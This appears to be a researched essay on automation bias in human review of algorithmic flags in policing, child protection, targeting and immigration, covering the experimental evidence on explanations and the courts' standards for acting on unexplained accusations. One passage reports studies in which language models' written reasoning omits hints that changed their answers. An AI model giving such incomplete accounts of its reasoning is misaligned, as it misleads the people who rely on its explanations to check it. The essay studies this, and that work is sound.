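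The improvement was greatest in complicated cases, including those in which the workers had said they were unsure. Uncertain people in the drone simulation were also the most likely to follow the machine, but following it made their decisions worse. The Colorado score contained real information, and the teams could also read the allegation. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone, although the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided.

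Neither county's tool gave reasons for its score, so an approver can evidently use a score well without an explanation of it. But the workers also had a separate account of the case from someone who was worried about a particular child. The dashboard gave no such account to a Chicago officer looking up a heat-list score, and the Israeli officers who said they approved Lavender's targets without looking at the raw intelligence had none either.

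### What a 95 percent acceptance rate means

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused a woman will attack her again. Officers answer questions about the case, and the system calculates a risk level from the answers. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that this level determines how the police protect the woman, from an occasional discreet check at the lowest level to an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the level by hand if they see a greater danger, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases.

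Critics often cite this figure as proof that officers accept the system's output without question. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas' summary of an outside audit, gives the same 95 percent and concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. Spanish officials gave a similar figure to The New York Times, whose investigation ran in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). These figures may not be independent, since the later accounts could all rely on the 2014 study.

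An acceptance rate alone can't show whether officers are checking. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. One officer reads every file and overrules exactly those 50. Another reads nothing and overrules 50 at random, which catches two or three of the wrong ones. Both have accepted 95 percent of the recommendations. To tell the officers apart, someone has to find out which recommendations were wrong, then compare how often each officer overruled the wrong ones and the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues could make that comparison in Allegheny County only because they could recalculate the scores.

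Spanish officers might also agree with VioGén because they supplied its evidence. An officer who has just recorded that a man has no weapon and has made no threats probably won't be surprised by a low score. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has run VioGén since its early years, told ABC News that officers who have used the tool a lot tend to trust its result, and that it reduces bias in professionals' own judgments. This could explain a high acceptance rate without automation bias, but this explanation would need evidence that the accepted scores were right.

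Later harm to the women does not establish whether officers were right to accept the scores. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 8 percent of women with a negligible risk score and 14 percent of those with a low score reported further harm. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 killings and found that 55 of the women had received one of those two scores. Some of them clearly needed more protection than they got. But women at low risk can still be killed, so if most women in the system have low scores, many of the deaths will be among them even if the scores are accurate. The figures also do not show what the officers knew when they accepted each score.

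According to the audit, as reproduced in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk level less often when they feel overworked. An officer's workload has no obvious bearing on how dangerous a man is, so busy officers may be leaving some low scores unchanged that they would otherwise have raised. The evidence is thin, however, because Eticas had no access to the system and acknowledges that the victims and lawyers in its sample were not representative.

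### Face matches in London and Detroit

People who overrule many flags may still check them badly. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six trials of live face recognition for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Cameras compared passers-by with a watch list, and officers looked at each alert before deciding whether to stop the person. Of the 42 alerts the researchers could assess, officers rejected 16 as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the system had identified eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

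The officers therefore rejected 38 percent of the alerts, a far higher rate than in Spain, yet most of the people they stopped were not the people they wanted. Before a stop, they mainly had two images to compare, and the software had already made that comparison. An officer can catch an obvious mistake, but a resemblance close enough to cause a false match may well mislead the officer too. Fussey and Murray also observed a presumption in favour of intervening. The Metropolitan Police objected that Fussey and Murray's report was negative and unbalanced. The identity check used new evidence, so it was a proper test, but it came only after officers had stopped an innocent person in the street.

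In the United States, police have arrested innocent people after similarly weak checks. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a watch theft. A facial recognition search using a poor image from a shop's security camera had returned his old driving licence photograph. The document containing the result warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor picked Williams. She had not witnessed the theft and had only seen the security video.

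The line-up repeated the face match, though the detectives may have seen it as a second piece of evidence. Software had searched a huge collection of photographs for someone who resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then agreed that Williams resembled him. It would have been much better to check where Williams was at the time of the theft. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police would not arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

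In February 2023, before that settlement, Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face match. She was eight months pregnant, and according to her lawsuit, nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. If that is true, her case fits the definition of automation bias better than the Williams case does, because the police arrested her despite evidence against the match.

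A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. This suggests that the Detroit cases reflect more than one department's failings. The share of wrong matches that lead to an arrest is still unknown, because police rarely publish how many matches they investigate and discard.

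### Time, paperwork and blame

De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research that links time pressure and complicated tasks to over-reliance on machines. More time helps only if people have something to examine. The Colorado teams had minutes for each family and used them to discuss an allegation. One Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds on a Lavender target. The officer would have gained little from another ten minutes with only the same name and the sound of a man's voice.

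Access to separate evidence seems to matter more than time, but the support for this comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways. None of them randomly assigned which approvers got a case file. The child-protection workers were trained professionals dealing with real families, while the drone simulation used students and online volunteers. Professionals might be less swayed by a robot's random advice, even with nothing to check it against.

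Paperwork rules can make it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. Home Office staff who use IPIC, an immigration tool, have to explain rejections but not acceptances. Training materials Privacy International obtained mention recommendations about deportation and bail conditions, so a careless acceptance could have serious consequences. The group complained to the Information Commissioner's Office in August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, used to review electronic monitoring, according to Computer Weekly. In a statement Privacy International published with its complaint, representatives of some migrants said that officials had sometimes accepted IPIC's recommendations in their clients' cases without giving reasons.

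The Home Office could reasonably want an explanation for each rejection, because it might reveal a fault in the tool's rules. But an unexplained acceptance leaves no record of whether the official read the file. Having to explain only rejections may also push unsure officials towards accepting. Measuring this effect requires knowing how often staff accept wrong recommendations.

Allegheny County made it even harder to disagree by requiring a supervisor's approval, but its workers still dropped a third of the reports the tool had labelled mandatory. They could tell the supervisor what the caller had said. An immigration official with a vague doubt and no supporting document would find it much harder to write a reason for a rejection. Requiring a short reason for acceptances too would remove the advantage of agreeing at the Home Office. It might also improve the checking, because the research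 that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found less automation bias among people who had to account for their decisions.

None of these studies tested what happens when officials face punishment for missing a real threat, but in two of them people seem to have been more careful about the mistake they most wanted to avoid. Allegheny's workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They may have looked harder for reasons to investigate because a missed report can end in a child's death, while an unnecessary visit upsets a family. In the drone simulation, where the instructions stressed that mistakes could kill children, people who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who had first identified enemies.

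That caution can also lead people to reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it with their own judgment. A commander who wants approvers to reject wrong flags therefore has to do more than tell them they are free to disagree. Approvers who expect punishment for every attacker they miss, but hear nothing about the innocent people they approve for attack, have good reason to accept a doubtful flag and may also overrule a correct warning not to fire.

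## Would giving reasons improve the human check?

Approvers often have no independent evidence about a case, so many researchers have hoped that showing them why the machine picked someone would help them catch errors. An approver who reads that a man scored highly because he often changes phones might know that he repairs phones for a living, and reject the flag. This works only if the explanation of a wrong flag looks wrong and the approver reads it closely enough to notice. In experiments, people have often accepted both the mistake and its explanation.

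### Dutch police and the getaway route

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested explanations on 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read about up to three crimes (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and, for each one, chose which of two places to go to to help close off the area. A mock AI recommended one of the places. The researchers knew from interviews with police which place most officers would think sensible. They randomized whether the AI recommended that place or the other one, and whether it gave an explanation.

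Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Without an explanation, trust averaged 5.26 when the advice matched police judgment and 4.73 when it did not. With an explanation, the averages were 5.25 and 4.98. Matching the officers' judgment had a statistically significant effect on trust, but the explanation did not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not blindly trust AI and are prone to confirmation bias, meaning they favour information that agrees with what they already think.

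The second part of that conclusion is slightly overstated, because officers rated their trust in even the unwelcome advice well above the middle of the scale. Neither place was the correct answer, so the study can't show whether officers who ignored the AI chose better. The advice was also about places rather than people.

The explanations contained very little. In the robbery, officers were told that robbers often flee by the highway, which they already knew, but nothing about this robbery, such as which way a witness saw the car turn. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that a general statement about offenders won't change an officer's mind, but it didn't test whether evidence about the case would. Two of the researchers later argued, with a third, that the value of an explanation in law enforcement depends on the officer, the task and the organisation (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen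 and Robeer, 2025, *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*).

### How software explains a score after the fact

The Dutch researchers wrote their explanations by hand. A working system has to produce one for every flag, and if nobody can read its model, a second program can construct an explanation after the model has given its score. LIME, a popular program of this kind, starts with the flagged person's record and makes many altered copies, each with some of the inputs removed or changed. It runs every copy through the model and notes the new score. Then it fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies that are closest to the real record:

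score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if the copy kept that input and 0 if not. Each w estimates how much that input raised or lowered the score. The approver sees the largest of these weights, usually as a bar chart, or as highlighted words if the input was text.

Such a chart can mislead because the simple formula may be a poor copy of the model. Suppose one model gives a man a score of 80 if his record shows both calls to a known militant and frequent changes of phone, and 20 otherwise. Another model gives him 80 if his record shows either, and 20 if it shows neither. SHAP, a second common method, averages how much each input adds to the score over every order of adding the inputs. For both models, SHAP assigns 30 points to each input when the record shows both. If somebody else made the calls, correcting the record would cut the first model's score to 20 but leave the second's at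 80. An approver would see the same chart for both models and could not tell whether the mistake mattered.

The altered copies can also describe people who could not exist, such as a man who makes hundreds of calls but has no phone, and the model's scores for them may mean little. Because LIME chooses its copies at random, it can produce two different charts for the same man.

Better methods could reduce these errors, but even a perfect chart would be based on the man's record, including any calls that somebody else made from his phone.

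### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested LIME's highlighted words, among other explanations, in experiments with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. If an AI is much more accurate than its users, they can improve just by agreeing with it, so their improvement doesn't show whether they can spot its mistakes.

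On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was reached 89 percent. People who also saw the highlighted words reached 88 percent, which was not a significant difference.

That small difference combined two larger, opposite ones. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people caught more of the AI's mistakes with an explanation, perhaps because most of those mistakes were obvious anyway.

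For the logic questions, the researchers had written a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Anyone reading those arguments was in a similar position to an approver reading a case against a suspect, because a competent writer can make a plausible case against many innocent people.

### Making people check, and making it easier

A designer might respond by forcing people to think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI advising them failed to recognise that ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

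On the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI picked the right ingredient 49 percent of the time. People who immediately saw the AI's suggestion and explanation did so only 8 percent of the time, and people with one of the three forcing designs did so 27 percent of the time. The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no evidence here that committing to an answer first works better than a delay. The forcing designs also did not improve accuracy across all questions, probably because people rejected more good advice too.

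Participants tended to prefer and trust the designs that left them worst at catching the AI's mistakes. An agency that chooses a screen based on staff preference could therefore pick the wrong one.

The photograph stayed on the screen, so participants who stopped to think could see the ingredient the AI had missed. Forcing approvers to think probably helps much less when, like the participants in the drone simulation, they have no evidence to look at again.

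Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people decide whether checking is worth the effort. In their five studies, with a total of 731 people, an AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze and was usually right about 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

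In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes, which took much longer to solve unaided, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", did not help because participants had to trace each step themselves. In the clearest version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

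These results show that explanations can help people catch errors, but the mazes were unusually favourable. The route always revealed the AI's mistake, and participants could check it against visible walls. A chart of input weights gives people nothing similar to check against. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation.

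### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Combining them worked better where people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone scored 81 percent and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI also scored 73 percent, but people alone scored 55 percent and the two together 69 percent, so people would have done better to follow the AI every time. People who are good at a task may also be good at knowing when to overrule a machine.

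In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a larger analysis in which AI agents collected results from 420 papers on generative AI. This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone (p = 0.002). The researchers call this finding exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

The measure also does not distinguish catching an AI's errors from trusting an accurate AI. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time and a person 70 percent, an explanation that persuades the person to accept everything will raise their accuracy by 20 points without helping them catch any of the AI's errors. That would be a gain for many purposes, but an approver who accepts everything is not doing the job of catching wrong flags.

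Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and reached a conclusion closer to the earlier analysis. They found that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often do not make decisions more accurate. Putting more effort into verification did reduce complacency, so Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that prompt people to check for themselves.

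### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a paragraph about a flagged person that reads much like a case officer's reasoning. But it generates its reasons as it does the rest of its text, by producing likely words, and that process doesn't guarantee that the paragraph mentions what led to the answer.

Researchers can test for omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question and then asking it again with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to the professor's option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25 percent of the time. Both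 models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes this method, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A paragraph that omits one influence may well describe others accurately. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also gives evidence that models trained to reason at length disclose such influences more often than other models. However, an approver may never see that reasoning. In tests of open-weight models for *Lie to Me* (2026), the visible answers often left out hints that the models had acknowledged in their internal reasoning.

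This kind of omission could be serious when the model works from a police file. Suppose an earlier officer's note in the file calls the man a likely courier. The model rates him highly because of that note, but its explanation mentions only his travel. The approver would take the travel to be the evidence, and might count the note as separate support for the model's conclusion.

Trials of how people respond to model-written reasons have been small, with mixed results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58 percent when the model argued for its answer, and 47 percent when it argued both for and against. With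 25 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that approvers should not be shown a one-sided case.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit on logic questions from the law school test. When the AI was wrong, people with a model-written explanation found the right answer 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for people who saw only the AI's answer. Each group had only 20 people. Model-written explanations brought no such benefit on visual puzzles, and in a separate study of 27 people they raised confidence but not accuracy.

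The difference between the tasks makes sense if what matters is whether the reader can check the argument. A logic question contains all the facts needed to test an argument about it, so a careful reader can find the faulty step. A paragraph about a stranger's travel gives the approver neither the travel records nor any way of knowing what else is in the stranger's file.

### Two displays for one flag

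Suppose a system gives a man a score of 83 as a suspected courier for an armed group. One version of the screen shows how much each input added to a starting score of 20. The other shows the dated records behind those inputs, with a link to each.

| Chart of input weights | Dated source records |
|---|---|
| Calls to known members: +34 | 41 calls to two known members, January to June 2025. Link to call log |
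| Change of phone user: +16 | Present user took over the phone on 9 August 2025. Link to subscriber record |
| Overnight trips: +13 | Six overnight trips, September to November 2025. Link to location log |

An approver who reads the records can see that every suspicious call took place before the man had the phone, so the model's calculation used another person's calls. The chart describes that calculation accurately, but it doesn't show that the calls were someone else's, and it even presents the handover as further evidence against him.

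The chart is more useful to someone examining the system as a whole. An auditor who compared thousands of charts might discover that the model relied heavily on nationality, or treated every change of phone as suspicious, and could then have the model corrected. A chart could also help an approver with little time decide which record to open first.

Records won't reveal every mistake. Families often pass on phones without telling the network, and then no subscriber record would show that the phone had changed hands. The approver could still notice that the last suspicious call was in June and ask who had the phone now. More seriously, the screen may omit the record that would clear someone, as with the analyst's note about the school in Minab. If a system retrieves only the records that raised a score, the approver will see a well-documented but one-sided case.

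The closest experimental comparison is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional AI, Theta, that was wrong half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, which the researchers call an explanation, and some came with links to sources. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

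| Shown with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links helped people whether Theta was right or wrong, while the explanation helped when Theta was right and did harm when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit on wrong answers, perhaps because people who had read a convincing paragraph saw less need to look further. Some explanations exposed a mistake. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself like this, but only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did.

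This is good evidence for showing sources, but it comes from trivia questions with public web pages as sources, and nobody has published a similar trial with a heat list or a target file. Even with links alone, people accepted 68 percent of the wrong answers. This may be mainly because few of them looked at the sources. Depending on the display, only 22 to 28 percent clicked on any. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier studies that also found that few people inspect the evidence behind an AI's answer. If the whole improvement from links came from the people who clicked, the links kept more than a third of them from accepting a wrong answer, but those people may have been more careful to begin with.

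Kim's participants earned the same fee whether they were right or wrong, so they had little reason to open a link. An approver has a stronger reason if somebody will later ask what they read, and the maze experiments suggest that people check more when they could lose something by making a mistake. But opening three records and comparing their dates takes a few minutes, so an agency that wants approvers to do this for every flag has to send them fewer flags or employ more approvers.

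## What reasons do courts require before police or border officials act?

Many agencies that could show approvers the facts behind a flag do not. The law often requires officials to have such facts before they act, though how much they need depends on the action. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Police need reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, to stop someone briefly, and they may frisk the person for weapons only if they also have reason to think the person is armed. Arrests and most searches require probable cause, which is a higher standard. Courts are still working out how much a flag counts towards either standard, but they have decades of experience with other accusations that come without reasons.

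### Tips, letters and dogs

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that Miami-Dade police had unlawfully frisked a 15-year-old boy. In October 1995, an anonymous caller told police that a young black man in a plaid shirt, standing at a particular bus stop, was carrying a gun. Two officers went there and found the boy, who fitted the description. He was doing nothing suspicious and they saw no gun, but they frisked him and found one. The caller's accurate description helped the officers find the boy but gave them no reason to believe that the caller knew about a gun. The address scores in ELITE, ICE's targeting app, likewise help officers find a person but give them no reason to suspect that person of breaking the law.

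Police can make up for a weak tip by investigating it. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), an anonymous letter accused a married couple of dealing drugs and predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and the husband would fly down to collect the car. Detectives confirmed that he flew to Florida, went to a hotel room registered in her name and set off north by car the next morning. The Supreme Court held that the letter and these observations together justified a search warrant, although the letter alone would not have. Earlier cases had required police to show both how an informant knew something and why anyone should believe the informant. Under *Gates*, a judge still considers both, but as part of deciding whether all the circumstances make it fairly probable that the search will find evidence of a crime.

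A drug-detection dog can't give its reasons. In the Supreme Court's *Florida v. Harris* (2013), an officer searched a truck after a dog called Aldo alerted at its door. The officer found ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo was trained to detect. Florida's highest court had required the state to produce exhaustive records of a dog's reliability, including its performance in the field, but the US Supreme Court rejected this as too rigid. The UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* explains that an alert from a trained and certified dog is normally enough for probable cause even without field records, although the defendant can challenge the dog's training and reliability. The Court preferred controlled tests because the testers know where the drugs are. When a search on the road finds nothing, the dog may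 have been wrong, or it may have smelled drugs that were no longer there.

A flag with no test results behind it is most like the call about the boy at the bus stop. Chicago's heat-list scores were such flags, since nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the model. A well-tested system has a better claim to be treated like Aldo, but the comparison is still generous to the system. Everyone understands that a dog's alert means this vehicle smells of drugs, while a risk score means only that someone's record resembles other people's. A dog also usually sniffs one car that an officer has already stopped, whereas software may search a whole city, where the base rate is far lower and the same false positive rate produces many more mistakes.

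*Gates* is the most useful of the three models for an approver. It allows police to start with an accusation they can't explain, provided they then find enough evidence themselves. That evidence has to bear on the accusation, so confirming that a flagged man lives at the listed address and drives the listed car would add almost nothing.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

In *Plausible Cause*, the law professor Brennan-Marquez (2017) imagines a "Contraband Detector" that searches for homes containing illegal weapons. It uses more than 100 inputs, and 80 percent of the homes it picks contain such weapons. When it picks a flat in New York, police ask for a search warrant, but the only fact they can offer the judge is the tool's success rate. If probable cause depended only on probability, 80 percent would surely be enough.

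Brennan-Marquez argues that the judge should refuse. On his account, police must be able to explain why the facts they observed suggest a crime, and the judge must be able to test that explanation. The judge asks whether the explanation makes sense, compares it with the best innocent explanation, and checks that it is consistent with other legal principles. Even if race or religion helped to predict crime, a search based on either would raise serious constitutional problems. A judge who saw only a success rate could not tell whether race or religion had produced the hit.

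Knowing the inputs may not be enough either. In another of his examples, 80 percent of homes that use ten times the average amount of electricity contain drug production. The connection is easy to understand, but heavy use also has many innocent explanations, and the meter reading can't show why a particular home uses so much. Officials in Xinjiang had the same problem with alerts about electricity use.

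Brennan-Marquez accepts that a hit from such a tool, like a dog's alert, can be one of the facts that support a police search, provided that people can understand the hit.

Other scholars give accuracy more weight. Brennan-Marquez cites Max Minzner, who argued in 2009 that judges should consider how often a method of finding suspects succeeds, and Erica Goldberg, who argued in 2013 for a numerical standard where police rely on machines. The case for this view is that a plausible story can easily be wrong. If officers' well-explained suspicions were right only 40 percent of the time, a judge who preferred them to the detector would, for the same total number of searches, allow three times as many of innocent people's homes.

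Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, takes a position between the two. He agrees that probable cause involves more than probability, but objects that the judge in the example knows unrealistically little about the detector. Investigators can test a black box by changing its inputs and watching the output. The engineers can say what data they trained it on and what they assumed. Selbst has argued that police should have to do such tests and disclose the results before they adopt a predictive system. He also points out that a good model already accounts for many innocent explanations. If a home's size helped distinguish a large family from a drug factory, a model with that information would adjust its estimate.

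As Selbst acknowledges, a model can do this only with information it has. A model with no data on who inherited whose phone can't allow for a phone that has changed hands, however accurate it is on average. From the tests he proposes, a judge would learn a lot about the system but little about the flat in New York. The tests should therefore be a condition of using a flag at all, but police should still need a fact about the particular person or place before they search a home or arrest anyone. For a lesser intrusion, such as watching one of two warehouses from the street, a good success rate may be enough.

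### Face matches before the judges

Several courts have recently considered how much weight to give a face match. In January 2025 an Ohio judge, Richard McMonagle, excluded evidence from a search in a Cleveland murder case because police had obtained the warrant using a match from the company Clearview AI. According to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*, he compared the match to information from an anonymous informant, which can't establish probable cause on its own. Prosecutors appealed, as the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert* notes.

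The clearest ruling came in November 2026 in *Osorio v. Kilmer*. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, had identified Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraudster, allegedly from a face match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only lets the lawsuit continue, so it does not establish exactly what he did.

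A federal judge in Michigan had ruled against Porcha Woodruff, the pregnant woman whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for a carjacking. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the claim against the officer who prepared the warrant because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). An important difference from Osorio's case is that a witness had picked Woodruff's photograph from a line-up after the facial recognition match.

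The American Civil Liberties Union had argued in a brief supporting Woodruff (ACLU 2024) that such a line-up is inherently suggestive. This is a strong argument, since the line-up in Robert Williams's case merely repeated the face match. It suggests that courts should ask whether a second piece of evidence could have exposed a mistake in the first. If a line-up counts as corroboration regardless of what led to it, police can satisfy the rule in *Osorio* with very little extra checking.

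Judges also depend on what police tell them. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he had identified Osorio. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) concerns the arrest of a Florida man, Mr Dillon, over an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. It alleges that the warrant application left out the poor quality of the image, Dillon's denial, physical differences between him and the suspect, and a licence-plate search indicating that his vehicles had not been in the county around that time. If this is true, the judge was given a face match and could not have known that police already had evidence against it. The case is one of more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial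 recognition*.

Defence lawyers can challenge a flag only if they know it exists. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* advises them to ask whether police described how they knew what they claimed, and whether the AI's inference was reliable. Courts asked essentially the same two questions about informants before *Gates*. Fan (2025), in the Minnesota Law Review, proposes requiring notice and disclosure before trial when police have used large datasets to identify a suspect. That would help people who go to trial, but Osorio and Woodruff were jailed before they could have received such notice.

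### Acting without suspicion

Police and border officials can often act on a flag without justifying it. At the US border, officers may carry out routine searches of travellers and their belongings without any suspicion. Inside the country, the Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that police may stop a driver for a traffic offence even if they have another motive. An officer who receives an unexplained flag about a car can therefore follow it until the driver commits a traffic offence, such as failing to signal, and then stop it.

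This may be happening on a large scale. Cushing's *probable cause*, a series of posts on Techdirt, quotes 404 Media's finding that secretive Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), police may not prolong a traffic stop to look for other crimes without reasonable suspicion, so the quality of the Border Patrol's flag would matter if officers kept the driver waiting for a drug-sniffing dog. If the driver agreed to a search, or drove on after a few minutes, a court would probably never examine the flag.

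Courts also disagree about whether police need a reason to search the data. In October 2026 an Oklahoma federal judge, Sara Hill, excluded evidence from a deputy's search of a licence-plate database. The deputy had looked up a car, apparently only because it had a California plate, and received a month of location data showing more than fifty sightings in several states. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the following month Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found her reasoning unpersuasive and allowed evidence from a similar database, ruling that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements. If higher courts agree with Lewis, police will be able to search millions of drivers' records for suspicious travel patterns without first suspecting any of them.

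### Secret scores and secret evidence

The best-known American ruling on a secret risk score concerns sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated the weighting of the inputs as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the company had calculated it.

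In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, noting that he could check the accuracy of the inputs, which came from his own answers and public records. It also said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required reports to carry written warnings about the program's secrecy and limitations. Checking the inputs is a valuable right that most people with a Chicago heat-list score lacked, but Loomis couldn't find out whether an error in one answer would have changed his score. The warnings may not achieve much either, since the one on Robert Williams's face match did not prevent his arrest.

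In national security cases, the government may refuse to reveal even the facts about the person. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen US citizens and permanent residents challenged their apparent inclusion on the no-fly list, which bars people from boarding aircraft. The government would neither confirm nor deny that they were on it. Judge Anna Brown, in Oregon, found this unconstitutional and ordered a new procedure under which listed people would learn the reasons, as far as security allowed, and could respond. Officials then told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list. But in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the new procedure even though the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence from the remaining plaintiffs.

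European courts have gone further in protecting the person accused. *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009) concerned foreign nationals whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists after the September 11 attacks. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates could see the secret evidence but could not discuss it with the detainees. The European Court of Human Rights held that a detainee must learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. Lawyers often call this information the gist of the case.

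The court found disclosure sufficient where the government had revealed specific allegations, such as meetings with named suspects at stated times and places. It found disclosure insufficient for two men accused of raising money for terrorists. The government had disclosed evidence that large sums had moved through one man's bank account and that the other had raised money through fraud, but it kept secret the evidence linking either man's money to terrorism. Someone told only that his bank balance looked suspicious can explain where the money came from, but he can't answer an undisclosed allegation about where it went. If the NSA disclosed the travel of Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist it had flagged, but not what connected that travel to al-Qaeda, he would have the same problem.

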